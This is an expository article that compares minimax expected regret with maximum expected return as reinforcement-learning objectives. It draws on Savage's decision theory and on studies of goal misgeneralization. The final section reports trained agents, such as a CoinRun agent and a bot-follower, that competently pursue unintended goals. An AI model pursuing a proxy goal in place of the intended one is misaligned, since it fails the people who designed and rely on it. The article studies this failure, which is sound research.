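# Minimax expected regret and maximum expected return as training objectives under distribution shift

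## Levels, expected return and regret

Maximum expected return and minimax expected regret are two objectives for training a policy by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Engineers usually maximize expected return, which means they look for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed collection of situations. Under minimax expected regret, they look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best achievable return across all situations. Leonard Savage published the minimax regret rule in 1951 as part of his work on decision theory.

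The choice between minimax expected regret and maximum expected return matters when a policy faces different situations in use than in training. A policy can score almost perfectly on average during training, then competently pursue a goal its designer did not intend in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two objectives protect against this failure.

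### Levels, policies and returns

A level is one fully specified situation, written θ. In a maze game, the level fixes where the walls and the goal are, while the rules for movement and reward stay the same across levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) makes the same distinction. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a level a "context" and requires that it stay fixed for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) lets the free parameters, such as extra forces pushing on a simulated robot, change at every time step, so its counterpart of a level is a whole sequence of settings. The definitions of return and regret apply in both cases.

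One of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built makes a good running example. A mouse moves on a 13-by-13 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The episode ends when it gets there or after 128 steps. The program that generates the mazes never checks for an open path, so in some of them the mouse cannot reach the cheese at all. Three levels are enough here:

- Level A has the cheese in the top-left corner.
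- Level B has the cheese somewhere else.
- Level U has the cheese behind walls, out of reach.

A policy π takes the level and the current state as input and gives a probability for each action. The mouse observes the walls, its own position and the cheese, so the policy always has enough information to tell A from B.

The expected return of a policy in a level is the total reward it collects there on average, with later rewards counting for less:

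V(π; θ) = average of ( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … )

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the mouse maze, an optimal policy that needs d steps to reach the cheese gets a return of γ to the power d − 1. With γ = 0.99 and eleven steps, the return is about 0.90. If the cheese is unreachable, d is infinite and the return is 0.

If we ignore discounting for simplicity, the best achievable return is 1 in A, 1 in B and 0 in U. We can compare two policies with made-up scores. One heads for the top-left corner whatever the maze looks like. The other heads for the cheese but fails to reach it in 3% of attempts.

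| Return in | Best achievable | Corner-seeker | Imperfect cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A (cheese in the corner) | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Level B (cheese elsewhere) | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Level U (cheese walled off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Training for the average

Training uses many levels, and some come up more often than others. Write Λ for a distribution over levels, with Λ(θ) the probability of level θ. The expected return over the distribution is the weighted average

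V(π; Λ) = sum over levels of Λ(θ) · V(π; θ)

The training distribution gives the probability of each level during training, and the deployment distribution gives the probability of each level in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the two. Benchmarks deliberately create this shift. In Procgen, a suite of video games with levels generated from numerical seeds, researchers usually train on 200 fixed seeds and test on the full range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the generalisation gap as the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. It warns against judging a policy by the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random on both sets of levels has a gap of zero.

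The maximum expected value (MEV) objective selects the policy with the highest V(π; Λ) on a fixed training distribution. Suppose the mouse trains on 99% level A and 1% level B. The corner-seeker averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 and the cheese-seeker averages 0.97, so MEV selects the corner-seeker over the cheese-seeker. This holds until level B makes up 3% of training, where the two averages are equal. If deployment is 10% A and 90% B, the corner-seeker's average drops to 0.10 while the cheese-seeker's stays at 0.97.

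In practice, pursuing MEV mostly means domain randomization, which repeatedly draws a fresh batch of levels from a fixed distribution, runs the policy in them, and updates it on the results. The technique became popular in robotics, where training on real hardware is slow and risky and simulators are imperfect. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be just one more variation for the model.

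That detector was an image model. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used the same idea to train a policy. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a target while 95 parameters of the simulation varied, including the mass of each arm segment, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The system drew new values at the start of every episode, and the training objective was the expected return averaged over those draws, which is MEV with a set of physical constants as the level. The policy then worked on a real arm with no further training.

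In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) define domain randomization as returning the policy with the highest average value when every simulated environment is equally likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term for any fixed distribution, whether or not the weights are equal. Both versions share a limitation that Dennis and colleagues point out, which is that good average performance across parameter values does not guarantee good performance in a particular difficult configuration.

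### What regret measures

A return of 0 in level U is nobody's fault. A return of 0 in level B is a failure, and the raw score cannot tell the two apart. Expected regret can, because it measures the policy against what was possible in that level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no policy does better in that level. The corner-seeker has regret 0 in A, 1 in B and 0 in U, while the cheese-seeker has regret 0.03, 0.03 and 0. In robotics, the "sim-to-real gap" that Chen and colleagues study is the simulator-trained policy's regret in one level, the real environment. It is the best achievable value there minus the value the policy gets.

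Averaging over a distribution works as it did for return:

G(π; Λ) = sum over levels of Λ(θ) · G(π; θ)

The word "expected" therefore covers two kinds of averaging. One is over chance within a level, meaning where the episode starts, which actions the policy draws and how the environment responds. The other is over which level comes up. G(π; θ) includes only the first kind.

Regret here is a difference in expected return, not an emotion, and a policy has it whether or not anyone learns what the better option was. Economists have a separate theory of regret, about people who anticipate how bad they would feel after a wrong choice and decide accordingly.

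Confusion with online learning is more likely, since that field uses the same word for a related quantity. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, consider a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. The gambler's regret after n plays is the total that the best single machine would have paid over those plays, minus the total the gambler actually collected. This regret accumulates during learning, so it still includes the early mistakes of a gambler who eventually settles on the best machine. G(π; θ) is computed for one finished policy in one level, so if training ends at an optimal policy, mistakes made during training don't add to it.

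Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish "expected regret", which compares a policy with the machine that turned out best on the payoffs that actually occurred, from "pseudo-regret", which compares it with the machine that is best on average. G uses the second benchmark, even though it is called expected regret. Suppose two machines each pay 1 with probability one half, independently, and there is a single play. Either choice earns 0.5 on average and no policy can do better, so G is 0. But the probability that at least one machine pays out is 0.75, so the bandit version of expected regret is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, all of it due to luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prefers the average-best benchmark for a similar reason, because random fluctuation over T rounds can be as large as √T, while an algorithm's pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of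 T.

### Why a fixed distribution makes no difference

Replacing return with regret sounds like a change of objective. On a fixed distribution it isn't one. Put the definition of G into the average and split it in two:

G(π; Λ) = [ sum over levels of Λ(θ) · max V(π′; θ) ] − V(π; Λ)

The bracketed term is the average of the best achievable returns. It depends on the levels and their probabilities but not on π, the policy being evaluated, so it is the same for every policy. Any increase in expected return therefore lowers expected regret by the same amount, and the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret. A policy within 0.01 of the best on one measure is also within 0.01 of the best on the other.

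In the mouse example, the bracket equals 1 on a mix of 99% A and 1% B. The corner-seeker's average regret is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the cheese-seeker's is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, so minimising average regret again selects the corner-seeker. Replacing return with regret therefore gives no protection if the training distribution stays fixed. The same is true of cumulative regret in online learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that minimising it in a given environment is equivalent to maximising the total expected reward.

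Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove something stronger for policies that can see which level they are in. For such policies the average of the best returns equals the best average return:

G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)

One direction holds because no single policy can beat the best policy for each level taken separately. For the other, we can combine the optimal policies for each level into one policy that follows the matching optimal policy in each level. A policy's return in a level depends only on how it behaves in that level, so the combined policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible expected regret is zero on any distribution. If the policy cannot observe which level it is in, this construction fails and the identity may fail too, but the two objectives still agree because the bracketed term is the same for every policy.

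### Adding the maximum

Minimax expected regret, or MMER, takes the distribution out of the designer's hands. For each policy, find the level distribution on which its expected regret is largest. Then choose the policy for which that largest value is smallest:

minimise over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Now Λ varies with the policy. The corner-seeker faces a distribution chosen to expose its failures, and the cheese-seeker faces a different one. The bracketed term is therefore no longer the same for every candidate, so the argument that the two objectives agree fails.

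The maximum over all distributions looks harder to work with than it is, because a single level always attains it. G(π; Λ) is a weighted average of the regrets in the individual levels, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry. Putting all the probability on the level with the largest regret gives exactly that entry. So

maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ) = maximum over θ of G(π; θ)

This assumes finitely many levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do; with infinitely many, regret might approach a limit that no level reaches. It also means that two definitions in the literature give the same maximum for any given policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the maximum over distributions, while Dennis and colleagues and, more recently, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) take it over single settings of the environment.

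One consequence is that training frequencies drop out of the objective. Level B counts in full whether it makes up 1% of training or one part in a million. (A training system still has to find level B before it can do anything about it, which is a practical difficulty of its own.)

| | Corner-seeker | Imperfect cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in level A | 0 | 0.03 |
| Regret in level B | 1 | 0.03 |
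| Regret in level U | 0 | 0 |
| Average return, 99% A and 1% B | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average regret, 99% A and 1% B | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Worst regret | 1 | 0.03 |

MEV selects the corner-seeker by 0.02, while MMER selects the cheese-seeker by a wide margin. Level U does not affect the decision because no policy can score above 0 there.

A designer would want neither policy, since a flawless cheese-seeker, with returns of 1, 1 and 0, would be optimal under both objectives. Regret is never negative, so an average regret of zero requires zero regret in every level with nonzero probability. When the policy can see the level, an exact MEV optimum on 99% A and 1% B therefore has to solve level B too. The objectives can still disagree in two cases. The first is when training stops short of the exact optimum, as real training does, because the corner-seeker's expected return is only 0.01 below that optimum.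 The second is when a level is missing from training. With B at 0%, the corner-seeker is an exact MEV optimum, and average return gives no reason to prefer another policy.

The two objectives can also disagree under exact optimisation if the choice of policies is limited. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels and six policies. The first policy scores 75 in every level. Each of the other five scores 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If a score of 75 or more counts as success, only the first policy always succeeds. When the levels are equally likely, its expected score is 75 and each of the others' is 80, so MEV does not choose it. Changing the levels' probabilities would not change this, because the other five policies' expected scores always have a mean of 80, so at least one of them is 80 or more. Minimax regret chooses the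 first policy because its maximum regret is 25, while each of the others' is 100.

The example holds only if the designer must pick one of the six policies outright. If a policy may instead choose one of the five specialists at random before each episode, it collects 80 on average in every level, so its worst expected regret is 20. MMER then ranks it above the steady policy, even though it fails outright one time in five. Expected regret averages over a policy's own random choices, so it can be low even when the policy occasionally fails completely.

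### What regret ignores and what it doesn't

Adding a constant c to every policy's return in a level leaves regret unchanged, because the best achievable return and the policy's own return both rise by c. For example, if the mouse gets 5 extra points in level U regardless of what it does, every regret in the table stays the same. A level therefore cannot dominate the regret objective merely because it raises or lowers every policy's return by the same amount.

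However, the constant has to be added to the return, not to the reward at each step. Mouse episodes end when the mouse reaches the cheese, so a bonus of 0.01 per step rewards the mouse for taking longer. Without discounting, a mouse that wanders for all 128 steps collects 1.28, while one that reaches the cheese in ten steps collects 1.10. The total bonus therefore depends on the policy, which changes the regrets.

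However, multiplying every reward in a level by a positive factor k also multiplies the regret by k, because both terms of the subtraction grow by k. If the cheese in level A were worth 10, the cheese-seeker's regret there would be 0.3, still below the corner-seeker's regret of 1 in level B. Past a factor of about 33, the cheese-seeker's regret would be larger, and MMER would pick the corner-seeker. MEV is also sensitive to reward scale, since multiplying a level's rewards by k has the same effect on the choice of policy as making that level k times as likely relative to the rest. But under MEV a designer can offset the scale by changing the probabilities. MMER has no probabilities to change, so the reward scale alone determines how much a failure in one level counts relative to a failure in another.

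Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep all returns between 0 and 1 for one of their two main theorems. This caps regret at 1 in every level, but the largest possible regret can still differ between levels because of discounting alone. With γ = 0.99, cheese 51 steps away is worth about 0.61, so a policy that ignores it has a regret of about 0.61. A policy that ignores cheese one step away has a regret of 1.

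## Savage's minimax-regret rule and the objections to it

Minimax expected regret began as a rule for statisticians who have to act on incomplete data. The statistician Abraham Wald built the framework in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage changed the quantity that Wald's rule minimises. Their "acts" and "states of the world" correspond to policies and levels in reinforcement learning, so most of the arguments about Savage's rule also apply to the training objective.

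### From Wald's rule to Savage's

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of a lot of manufactured units, an unknown share of which are defective. An inspector prefers to accept the lot if that share is below some threshold and to reject it otherwise. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the inspector decides from a random sample. Wald's theory compares plans that specify how to sample and which decision to make after each possible result. A plan's risk is the average loss from wrong decisions plus the average cost of sampling.

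The risk depends on the true share of defectives, which the inspector doesn't know. If the inspector had a probability for each possible share, they could average the risks and pick the plan with the lowest average. Wald thought such probabilities often don't exist or are unknown. For those cases he proposed the minimax rule, which means choosing the plan whose highest risk is lowest.

Wald offered little argument for his minimax rule. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) quotes a passage in which he compares the problem to a two-player game, with Nature choosing the true state. He concedes that Nature doesn't want to maximise the experimenter's risk. But since the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, Wald thinks it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did want this.

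Savage had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked him to review Wald's book and explain the new theory informally, and the review became his 1951 article "The Theory of Statistical Decision". In it he defined an act's loss in each state as how much less it earns than the best available act, a quantity now called regret. He contrasted this with negative income, which is the act's earnings with the sign reversed. The two are equal only if the best achievable income in that state is zero. According to Giocoli, Savage wrote that nobody had ever suggested a serious justification for minimising maximum negative income when the two differ.

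In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) uses "loss" rather than "regret" because "regret" sounded emotional to him and might suggest that the person always finds out which act was better. Wald credited him in conversation with the loss version of the rule, but Savage played down his contribution. He noted that in Wald's typical problems the best achievable income is zero in every state, so the loss and income versions give the same answer.

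### The procedure on a table

Write the acts as rows, the states as columns and the incomes as entries. Savage's rule then takes four steps:

1. Find the highest income in each column.
2. Subtract each entry from the highest income in its column to get the regret.
3. Find the largest regret in each row.
4. Choose the row whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose act a earns 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while act b earns 2 and 4. The highest income is 8 in state 1 and 4 in state 2.

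| | Income in state 1 | Income in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Act b | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The rule picks a. The maximin rule, which maximises the lowest possible income, picks b, because b always earns at least 2 and a may earn nothing. At even odds, a has an expected income of 4 and b has 3, so maximising expected income also picks a, but a has the higher expected income only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.4.

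### Why Savage rejected worst-case income

Maximin income and minimax negative income are the same rule, since minimizing the largest negative income maximizes the smallest income. Savage's main objection to this rule was that a person who follows it may have to ignore evidence.

In his example, a person about to use a ladder realises that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one loses 1 unit whether or not it was sound. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person should throw it away, which is reasonable so far. Now suppose that a free test is right 90% of the time, for sound and defective ladders alike, and that the person can use the ladder if it passes and discard it if it fails.

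| | Income if defective | Income if sound | Lowest income | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the ladder | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use the ladder | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Follow the test | −1.9 | 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

The maximin choice is still to discard the ladder, even if it passes a more accurate test, because any chance of passing a defective ladder brings the lowest expected income from following the test below −1. With a test that is right 99.9% of the time, following it earns −1.009 on average if the ladder is defective. Savage called the negative-income rule "utterly untenable" for statistics on these grounds. The minimax-regret choice is to follow the test, because the loss of one unit on a defective ladder is unavoidable and so adds no regret to any act.

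The same argument appears in recent economics. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) model a decision-maker who learns from data of unknown quality. In the simplest case, she thinks a proposition has a 50% chance of being true and then receives one signal about it. The signal is right with probability π, and she knows only that π is between 0.5 (pure noise) and 1. She must decide in advance what to believe after each signal, and her penalty is the squared distance between her belief and the truth.

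Under maximin, the worst case is pure noise, and her best response is to ignore the signal and stay at 0.5. Che and colleagues prefer minimax regret for this reason. It compares her belief with that of someone who knows π and would move to π after a positive signal. If she moves to x, her regret is (π − x)², which is largest at one of the two extremes, π = 0.5 or π = 1. Staying at 0.5 gives a largest regret of 0.25. Moving to 0.75 gives a regret of 0.0625 at both extremes, and any other belief has a larger maximum. After a negative signal, she moves to 0.25.

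The strength of this objection to maximin depends on whether the data could really be worthless. If a maximin decision-maker knew that π was at least 0.7, her worst case would be a signal of quality 0.7, and she would move her belief to 0.7. The ladder case can arise even when the test is informative, because discarding the ladder is the best act if it is defective and earns just as much if it is sound, so no other plan can have a higher minimum income.

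Minimax regret slows learning in the same model. As the number of signals n grows, the worst-case quality moves towards pure noise at a rate of 1/√n, so the largest regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. If the true quality is fixed and better than noise, the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, but her error shrinks roughly like e to the power −C√n, where C is a positive constant, while the error of someone who knows the quality shrinks exponentially in n. With enough data, she always moves her belief less than the evidence warrants. Che and colleagues call the slower learning the price of robustness.

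### Choosing an act at random

Wald and Savage both allowed mixed acts, in which a person picks among the available acts at random with chosen probabilities. In the table with a and b, let p be the probability of picking a. The expected regret is then 6(1 − p) in state 1 and 4p in state 2. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which is at p = 0.6, where both are 2.4. Randomizing therefore lowers the largest expected regret from 4 to 2.4, although the person's actual regret can still be 4 or 6.

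No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If state 1 has a weight of 0.4 and state 2 a weight of 0.6, the weighted average regret is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for a and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for b, so every mixture of the two also averages 2.4. A mixture's largest regret can't be lower than its average, so 2.4 is the minimum. Savage uses this kind of argument to show that an act is optimal under his rule.

The weights are also the probabilities at which a and b have equal expected income, so somebody who believed them would be content with either act or any mixture of the two. Giocoli notes that Wald proved more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, a minimax solution is also the best solution for some set of probabilities. A person who follows the rule therefore often acts like an expected-value maximiser with particularly awkward beliefs.

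Mixing also helps someone who follows maximin. Picking a with probability 0.2 gives an expected income of 3.2 in both states, compared with a guaranteed 2 from b alone. Mixing never helps someone who maximises expected income on given probabilities because, as Savage observes, a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

Savage used a guessing game to connect mixed acts with ordinary statistical practice. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess the denomination of the odd coin and loses 8 for a wrong guess. The player may first pay 1 to look at one coin.

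- If the player doesn't look and tosses a fair coin to guess, the expected loss is 4.
- If the player always looks at coin 1, seeing a penny there doesn't reveal whether coin 1 is the odd one. The best guarantee is still 4, plus the fee of 1.
- If the player looks at a random coin and guesses the opposite denomination, the guess is wrong only when that coin is the odd one. The chance of this is one third, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67.

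The third plan is optimal under Savage's rule, and he thought any practising statistician would recommend it once the player had decided to look. Random sampling is a mixed act, and the example shows that a worst-case rule would favour it because a fixed choice of coin can be uninformative in a way that a random choice is not.

### How an unchosen act can change the choice

Regret compares each act with the best available one, so it depends on which other acts are available. The statistician Herman Chernoff based an objection on this. Suppose first that the person has to choose an act outright, and add to the earlier table an act c that earns 1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The highest income in state 2 then rises from 4 to 9.

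| | Income in state 1 | Income in state 2 | Largest regret before adding c | Largest regret after adding c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 8 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Act b | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Act c | 1 | 9 | not available | 7 |

The choice moves from a to b, even though the person doesn't choose c. Nothing about a or b has changed, and the person has learned nothing about the states. Economists call this menu dependence. Maximin doesn't have it, because an act's lowest income doesn't depend on the other acts on offer.

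If mixed acts are allowed in this example, the best choice after adding c is a with probability 7/16 and c with probability 9/16, which gives a largest regret of about 3.94. This choice uses the new act, so it is less strange that adding c changed the result. But Savage showed that even with randomisation, adding an act that isn't used can change the best choice from one pure act to another. He compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken or a ham.

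A dinner with made-up scores can reproduce the butcher's case. The host doesn't know which of two tastes the guests have.

| | Score with taste 1 | Score with taste 2 | Largest regret without goose | Largest regret with goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 8 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| Duck | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Ham | 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Goose | 15 | 0 | not available | 20 |

The rule picks chicken when goose is not on offer and duck when it is. Weighted averages of regret over the two tastes show that no mixture of dishes does better in either case. Without goose, equal weights give chicken an average regret of 2 and give duck and ham 2.5 each. With goose, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give duck 5, chicken 5.5, goose 6 and ham 7. In each case, the chosen dish alone has the lowest average, and its largest regret equals that average. Every other dish or mixture has a larger worst regret, because its worst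 regret is at least as large as its average.

The problem arises only when the new option is the best one in some state. Otherwise, the highest income in each state stays the same, and so do the existing regrets. The mathematician John Milnor used this distinction in "Games against Nature" (1954), where he compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. One of his axioms requires that adding an option never change the ranking of the old ones. Minimax regret fails this axiom but satisfies a weaker version, which applies only when the new option doesn't raise the highest income in any state.

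Minimax regret is menu-dependent, but unlike maximin it satisfies the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Roughly, the axiom says that if a coin toss may give you some fixed result whatever you choose, that possibility shouldn't affect your choice. Suppose the person again chooses between a and b, but with probability one half gets h regardless of the choice, where h earns 0 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. Choosing a now has an expected income of 4 in both states, while choosing b has 1 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. Maximin picks b without the coin toss but a with it, since a now guarantees 4 and b only 1. The regrets are half of what they were, so the largest are 2 for a and 3 for b, and the regret rule still picks a. The same holds for any fixed result, because it adds the same amount to every act in a given state, and such additions don't affect regret.

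Whether menu dependence or a failure of independence is worse depends on what the rule is for. Savage agreed with Chernoff that it would be absurd to say the rule finds the best act. He replied that nobody he knew of claimed this, and that the rule was a rule of thumb for cases where people have no workable idea of which act is best. He also read it as a compromise within a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after hearing that goose is available, and nobody would find this strange. According to Giocoli, Savage had made the same point in 1951.

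Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, offers a different defence, based on what regret measures. He argues that everyone should reject an act if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. An act's largest regret is the most it falls short of the optimum in any state, so the minimax-regret act is, in his phrase, "uniformly nearest to optimal". On this view, menu dependence isn't surprising, since the optimum itself depends on which acts are available.

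Manski also notes that economists usually treat the set of choices, or menu, as given. Menu dependence can't cause an inconsistency within one such problem. It matters when someone has to decide which options to include, because an unrealistic option that is excellent in one state can change which option minimizes maximum regret. In the training objective, the menu is the set of policies over which the designer takes the maximum, so it stays the same unless the designer changes what the policies can do or observe.

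### Ignoring probabilities

Menu dependence makes the rule's choices inconsistent. The Bayesian objection is that the rule can also lead to bad choices, because it ignores probabilities even when the person has good estimates of them. Suppose state 1 in the first table has a probability of 0.05. Act a then has an expected income of 0.4, and act b has an expected income of 3.9. The rule still picks a, or picks a with probability 0.6 if mixing is allowed.

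In 1954, Savage gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet has a regret of 1 unit if the engines survive, and refusing it has a regret of 1 unit if they don't. Under the minimax-regret rule, one tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take it, but Savage expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

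A less obvious example comes from estimation. A person estimates a coin's probability of heads from n tosses, and the loss is the squared error. The usual estimate is the share of heads observed. The minimax estimate moves that share towards one half by a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the distance. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the usual estimate is 0.80 and the minimax estimate is about 0.77.

The adjustment makes the expected loss the same for every coin. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate's advantage is only about 0.6% when the probability of heads is exactly one half. The usual estimate is better once the true probability is more than about 0.04 away from one half. Its advantage is 3.5% at a probability of 0.6, and it makes no error for a coin that always lands heads. A person would prefer the minimax estimate only if they were fairly confident that the coin is close to fair. Savage called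 this a valid objection and concluded that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb".

Savage's own theory made the objection harder to avoid. In the first part of the 1954 book, he shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under personal probabilities. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that if you would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer that act before you know whether the event occurs. If the theory is right, a consistent person always has probabilities to use. Giocoli reports that Savage already thought in 1951 that an individual is never completely ignorant, and therefore defended minimax mainly as a rule for groups.

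Members of a group may assign different probabilities and have no agreed way to choose between them. For each member, the regret of an act is the expected utility that he or she thinks the group gives up by not taking the best act. Minimising the largest such regret ensures, in Savage's words from 1951, that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". In his 1954 book, he imagines Peter and Paul, who have to bet together on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that the split was 55% to 45% in favour, and Paul is certain that it was 55% to 45% against. Without a sample of the ballots, the largest loss would be 0.5. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks the probability of betting wrongly is only about 0.0008, so both can accept the plan without changing their minds.

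Savage saw problems with the group version too. The number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference, so a single dissenter counts as much as everyone else combined. Members could also gain by misreporting their probabilities.

Savage defended the rule for an individual on the grounds that a person's probabilities can be vague. He imagines telling a critic who prefers another act that his own choice can't lose him more than a certain amount, and that the critic can't say the same. The critic replies that Savage's own probabilities favour the other act. Savage answers that he may not know his own mind well enough to rely on those probabilities, but he is sure of the bound. This defence works only if the bound is small compared with the possible losses from the alternatives. Savage thought this was often true when observations are cheap, because a few of them can sharply reduce the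 largest possible loss.

If a person without probabilities instead treats all states as equally likely, their choice depends on how they divide up the states. If we split state 2 in the first table into two states with the same incomes, each of the three states gets a weight of one third. Act a now averages 2.67 and act b averages 3.33, so the choice switches from a to b even though only the description has changed. The regret rule makes the same choice as before, because repeating a column doesn't change any row's largest regret.

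But the regret rule still requires a judgement about which states to include. If we add a third state in which a earns 0 and b earns 20, a's largest regret becomes 20 and the rule picks b, no matter how unlikely the new state is. Leaving the state out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Savage's defence applies only to states that aren't "nearly incredible" by common sense, and Manski acknowledges that the list of possible states is subjective.

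Manski has argued since 2000 that economists should make more use of this kind of decision theory, including when choosing between treatments. One simple way to choose is to pick the treatment with the best average outcome in the data. He cites research, some of it his own, showing that this method has a sound basis in statistical decision theory when the data come from an ideal randomised trial. The method may lack that basis when the data are observational, because people who received one treatment may differ from those who received another.

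People often know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. For these cases, Manski mentions a hybrid rule that minimises the largest average regret over all the probability distributions the person considers possible. Suppose the person with acts a and b knows only that the probability of state 1 is at most 0.2. The average regret of a is then between 3.2 and 4, and that of b is between 0 and 1.2. The hybrid rule picks b, while the full minimax-regret rule would still pick a.

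## How a high average return can leave the goal unmet

The corner-seeking mouse that averages 0.99 in training navigates every maze competently, but it goes to the corner even when the reward is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even if the reward function is correct throughout. During training, the unintended goal leads to almost the same behaviour as the intended one, so both usually earn the same reward.

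### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use an agent in a simulated 3D world to show how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. The agent earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. During training, it learns to follow another bot that often visits them in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was not goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its capabilities.

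They then replaced the helpful bot with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it was getting. Because it competently pursued the wrong goal, it scored far below a policy that acts at random or does nothing, which usually earns 0 or 1 in this world.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. They count a system as capable if it would need only a little further training to achieve the goal, compared with learning the task from scratch, though they call this test provisional. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so "pursuing a goal" describes only its behaviour.

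Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization slightly differently, as low reward combined with behaviour that looks goal-directed. To measure how goal-directed behaviour is, they compare two explanations of a path through a grid: that an agent was heading for a goal, or that a fixed rule turned each observation into an action. They tested this on paths they had constructed. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

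### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally, using modified versions of several Procgen games. They called it "objective robustness failure" in their 2021 preprint and took the present name from Shah and colleagues for the 2022 conference version.

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. In test levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

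The goals "run to the right" and "go to the end wall" both explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the part of the training system that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent and the reward predictor had learned different proxies for the coin, which suggests that it is hard to guess in advance what a system will learn.

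Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. They report that doing this in just 2% of levels "greatly improved" goal generalisation and that larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the result slightly more strongly, saying that 2% prevented the failure. Because an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the right, Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a baseline that treats the coin as invisible.

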